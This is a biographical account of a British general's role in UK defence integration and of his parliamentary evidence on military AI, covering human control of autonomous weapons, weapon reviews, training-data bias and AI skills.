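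In March 2024 Copinger-Symes told MPs that the services so often ended up with separate systems because a unit with an urgent task is tempted to buy its own cloud storage and software, which is the quickest option. He saw a balance between "moving quickly on your own and going a long way together". He did not want defence to pay for the cloud "15 or 50,000 times", or to buy the same dataset repeatedly, but he also wanted soldiers and analysts to sit beside the programmers, which is easier in a small local project.

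James Cartlidge, then the minister for defence procurement, expected the authority to act as a "failsafe watchdog" in a new procurement system due to start on 8 April 2024, warning if a service had overlooked something important. Neither man told MPs whether the authority could stop a programme that did not fit with the rest. Without that power, it would still have relied heavily on persuasion.

Copinger-Symes was also responsible for building the Integrated Global Defence Network. The ministry generally uses "global defence network" to refer to its overseas bases, attachés and other staff, more than to computers. He developed the command's strategy and ran its internal reform programme, SOLARIUM, about which little is public. As Principal Personnel Officer, he represented the command in defence-wide work on personnel.

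### Joint Force Development

In August 2023 he took on a second job as Director General Joint Force Development. Joint Force Development prepares the services to fight together by studying future conflict, writing joint doctrine (the agreed principles for how forces operate) and overseeing joint education and training. Air Marshal Ian Gale, who is also recorded as Director General, was very probably his predecessor.

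The two jobs fitted together reasonably well, since one dealt with whether equipment was compatible and the other with how people learned to use it. Joint Force Development also included the centre at Shrivenham that leads legal reviews of new weapons, and peers questioned him about such reviews a month later.

### Two hearings on military AI

Copinger-Symes twice gave evidence to Parliament on AI, both times alongside Cartlidge and Paul Lincoln, the ministry's second permanent secretary. On 7 September 2023, they appeared before the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). The committee was examining autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without further human input. On 19 March 2024, they appeared before the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee, which was examining whether the ministry and British industry had the capacity and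 expertise to develop AI for defence.

The Lords committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023. One of its main conclusions, according to the House of Lords' *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*, was that the ministry had to put into practice its promise to be "ambitious, safe and responsible". The 2024 general election interrupted the Commons inquiry, and the new Defence Committee finished it. The committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence*, published on 10 January 2025, left the ethics of autonomous weapons to the Lords and concentrated on whether the ministry was ready to use AI.

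### Human control of weapons

Government policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in the use of weapons. Cartlidge explained this to both committees with the example of Phalanx, a Royal Navy gun that shoots down incoming missiles. Once a commander has decided to switch it on, it can fire without further instruction, but people have already set limits on what it may shoot. On this view, human involvement can come at any stage of a weapon's life, including its design.

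Richard Drax MP asked which equipment would not benefit from AI. Copinger-Symes named the nuclear programme as the obvious case for great care and said that, when it came to killing people, "you want to have human involvement quite close to that decision". Lincoln was firmer, telling MPs that Britain was not using AI in its nuclear weapons systems.

The difference between the general's answer and the minister's would matter for a weapon that searches for its own targets. Lord Fairfax had asked the witnesses about a swarm of defensive drones that, once a person releases it, decides for itself how to fight an attacking swarm. Cartlidge thought this arguably lawful if the programming set tight limits. If a commander sent a similar swarm against vehicles with people inside, the last human decision could come long before anyone died. That decision might satisfy a rule that counts design and release,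 but it would be hard to describe as close, and nobody on the sub-committee asked Copinger-Symes how close he meant.

The Lords committee wanted the government to define "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons. The government refused in the Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) because it feared that others would use any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning such weapons. It added that a battle at sea or a fast air-defence system might justify more autonomy than fighting in a complex urban area. The policy therefore sets no fixed limit on how far removed a person can be from the decision to kill, and the general's remark describes an attitude more than a rule.

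He also told the Lords that international humanitarian law "does not ask us to lose". He said that soldiers receive legal and ethical training from their first day, and that a junior officer has to teach the lesson on the law of armed conflict in person.

Lord Grocott was worried about people who kill from a desk thousands of miles away. Copinger-Symes replied that this was a problem of distance and had nothing to do with autonomy as such. The Army had traditionally concentrated its chaplains on troops going overseas, but people could now take part in operations, including cyber operations, from Britain and go home to their families that night. He wanted them to have the same pastoral care and comradeship as deployed troops, and said the forces were still working out how to provide it.

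### Testing weapons that learn

The Bishop of Coventry asked how the ministry would train people to use a weapon that went on learning after it entered service. Copinger-Symes said the forces already trained individuals, and then teams, with their equipment. If a machine taught itself to do something new, it would have to go through the safety and ethical checks again. He said the ministry was considering how to do this in the field, but was "probably not there yet".

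One of those checks is an Article 36 review, named after the treaty article that requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be lawful. The bishop asked how long a review took, but neither Copinger-Symes nor Lincoln could say. Cartlidge later reported that the time varied widely and that there was probably no record of average times. The length matters because repeated checks are useful only if they keep up with what the machine is learning.

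The Lords committee asked the government to show Parliament that it had an effective system for reviewing weapons that keep learning, with thresholds for starting a new review. In its reply, the Ministry of Defence accepted that its reviews would have to adapt and said a new one would be appropriate after "material changes" to a weapon, but it set no threshold. A system that alters itself slightly every day may never make a single change that looks material, so the committee's question remained largely unanswered. The ministry published more detailed policy on dependable AI later that year, according to its *Laying the Groundwork* (2025).

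Lord Hamilton asked what the ministry would do if an AI system killed its operator in a trial. Copinger-Symes said the forces would investigate and stop using all similar systems until they understood the cause. Otherwise, he said, troops would not trust or use the equipment.

### The tank in the wrong landscape

He explained how limits in training data, the examples from which an AI system learns, can make a military system less reliable. Someone teaching a system to recognise cats can use pictures from the whole internet, but pictures of an enemy tank come mostly from places where British forces have operated or intelligence agencies have looked. If nearly all of them show the tank against dark green European countryside, the system may fail to spot it in a desert, a jungle or the Arctic.

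Copinger-Symes proposed filling the gaps with synthetic data, in this case artificial pictures. Three years earlier, people would have had to assemble these by hand. He was fairly confident that generative AI could now turn one picture of the tank into versions with many landscapes and kinds of camouflage, although he admitted he had not tried it.

Lord Browne objected that the people and AI models that make synthetic data have biases of their own. Copinger-Symes agreed that eliminating bias was impossible, and said developers could control only for the biases they knew about. The concession was important because an enemy will look for weaknesses the developers missed.

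The Lords committee thought it might be impossible to test an autonomous weapon against every situation it could meet. It recommended continuous audits of datasets and, where appropriate, independent certification. The government promised rigorous testing and better tools for checking data, but did not commit to independent certification.

### Where he expected AI to help

Copinger-Symes told the Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee in September 2023 that most of the ministry's AI for recognising military targets was still in research and development. The forces had already used commercial tools during that year's evacuation from Sudan to find gatherings of civilians and safe places to move people. The ministry was comparing the military systems, as they developed, with the older method of "having 10 imagery analysts looking at the same thing". The committee later recommended this kind of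 comparison.

Six months later, he told MPs that AI would probably make its earliest difference in intelligence, by working through large amounts of data. He thought Britain would have to be very good at cyber-security because the threat was rising "day by day". He also described how AI could search sensor data for submarines in a very large ocean. Britain was working on this with Australia and the United States under their AUKUS defence partnership.

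Part of that work was a trial of an AI framework for the P-8, a maritime patrol aircraft that all three countries fly. The Defence Committee later credited Copinger-Symes with the example, although Cartlidge had raised it first. Copinger-Symes wanted the three countries to solve one real problem together, work out common data standards in the process, and then extend those standards to other projects and to NATO.

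He has also divided the uses of data-driven tools into analysis, automation and autonomy. Nearly all the examples he gave Parliament were of analysis, in which software finds something and a person decides what to do about it. These uses are quite different from the weapons that most worried the Lords.

When asked whether Britain was developing defences against other countries' autonomous weapons, he said that of course it was, and that many existing defences would work against them. The Lords committee concluded that too little was being done. The government replied that significant work was under way but gave no military examples, so outsiders cannot easily judge who was right.

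### Skills, pay and esports

Baroness Doocey asked how the ministry's pay for AI specialists compared with the private sector's. Lincoln said it could be half as much, or less. Copinger-Symes said defence was "never going to compete financially" but could offer excellent training and fascinating work. He doubted that people working on AI in a bank would say the same of their jobs.

Copinger-Symes expected many specialists to leave after five to seven years. He did not think this mattered, because they would take their skills to defence companies, intelligence agencies or other industries, where the country would still benefit. The range appears to have been his own estimate, since Lincoln had no retention figures with him.

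The argument is stronger for the country than for the ministry. Defence needs experienced specialists to judge what companies offer it. If the best ones leave for those companies, they may leave the ministry understanding the products much less well than the sellers do. The Lords committee wanted enough qualified staff to scrutinise such offers and said the pay gap "cannot be allowed to continue".

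By March 2024 the ministry had narrowed the pay gap for some staff. Lincoln told MPs that a new framework broadly matched the median private-sector rate in three civil service grades and could add up to £18,000 to a salary.

When Sarah Atherton MP asked whether defence had the resources and skills to keep up, Copinger-Symes said that "the easy answer is no" and that the nation lacked them too. He wanted more apprenticeships, closer work with universities and "zig-zag" careers, in which people move between the forces, the civil service and industry. Besides the reservists he had mentioned in 2022, some very senior specialists gave their time for free. He thought these were the right measures but was not satisfied with their pace.

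The Defence Committee quoted that last admission in 2025 and recommended industry placements and a recruitment campaign for specialist reservists. It criticised the ministry more sharply for publishing very little about which AI skills it needed, which made it hard to tell whether any of these measures were large enough.

The committee was also unimpressed by the training of senior leaders. Copinger-Symes had told the Lords that the most senior people in defence met about every six weeks to learn about technology. He said it had been difficult to suggest to the heads of the armed forces and the ministry that their top leaders needed lessons. By March 2024 about 40 leaders had joined the programme, but only one of its six sessions had been on AI.

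He also promoted esports, or competitive video gaming, across defence. His official biography gives two reasons: esports could improve digital and cyber skills, and it appeals to audiences outside the forces. The second is more convincing. Gaming may well attract people comfortable with computers, but they would still need to learn how to defend a network.

### The Commons committee's verdict

Atherton had suggested to the witnesses that defence had "pockets of excellence" in AI but lacked scale and cohesion. Copinger-Symes said this was "not a bad way of describing it". The Defence Committee similarly concluded that the ministry still treated AI as "a novelty or a niche interest".

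The committee blamed this partly on how the ministry divided responsibility. The Defence AI Centre was headed by a one-star officer, the equivalent of a brigadier, which the committee took as a sign that the Centre had limited influence over the rest of defence. It wanted the Chief of the Defence Staff to lead the transformation of the armed forces, and Strategic Command to make sure that AI worked across the services. Strategic Command's task closely resembled what Copinger-Symes's Integration Design Authority was supposed to do, which suggests that the committee did not think the command's existing role was clear or strong enough.

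Many small companies could not afford the secure premises they needed to work with secret data. Copinger-Symes told MPs that synthetic data need not be secret, so a company could train a model on it outside the ministry's most secure systems and bring the model inside later. The committee took up the idea and recommended that, when security required it, the ministry supply synthetic datasets to companies bidding for contracts.

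He was optimistic about changing the ministry's culture because he thought soldiers on operations already behaved in the right way, learning quickly from mistakes and taking good ideas from people of any rank. The comparison is fair but limited. An enemy punishes delay on operations almost at once, while an official who buys equipment has to follow rules on public money and may suffer more for a failed experiment than for a slow success.

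The Defence Committee published the government's reply, *Government response to Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence*, on 4 April 2025. The committee had asked in January for much the same detailed plan that defence leaders were still promising some months after the reply. In their letter to staff, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*, Healey, Knighton and Pearce undertook to set out "what we will do, by when".

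### Knighthood, handover and retirement

Copinger-Symes received a KCB knighthood in the 2025 New Year Honours. Officers of his rank often receive this honour late in their careers, so it probably recognised his service as a whole.

While deputy commander, he was Colonel Commandant of The Rifles, which meant looking after the regiment's traditions and representing its interests. He was also Honorary Colonel of the First Aid Nursing Yeomanry, a women's volunteer corps.

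He stayed on as deputy commander after the command was renamed in September 2025. Air Marshal Suraya Marshall succeeded him on 28 November, and he retired from the Army on 22 May 2026, according to the London Gazette (2026).

The speakers' agency JLA offers him for events. The Business Appointment Rules, which govern jobs taken after Crown service, require officers of his rank to seek clearance for new work during the two years after they leave. For him, that period ends in May 2028.
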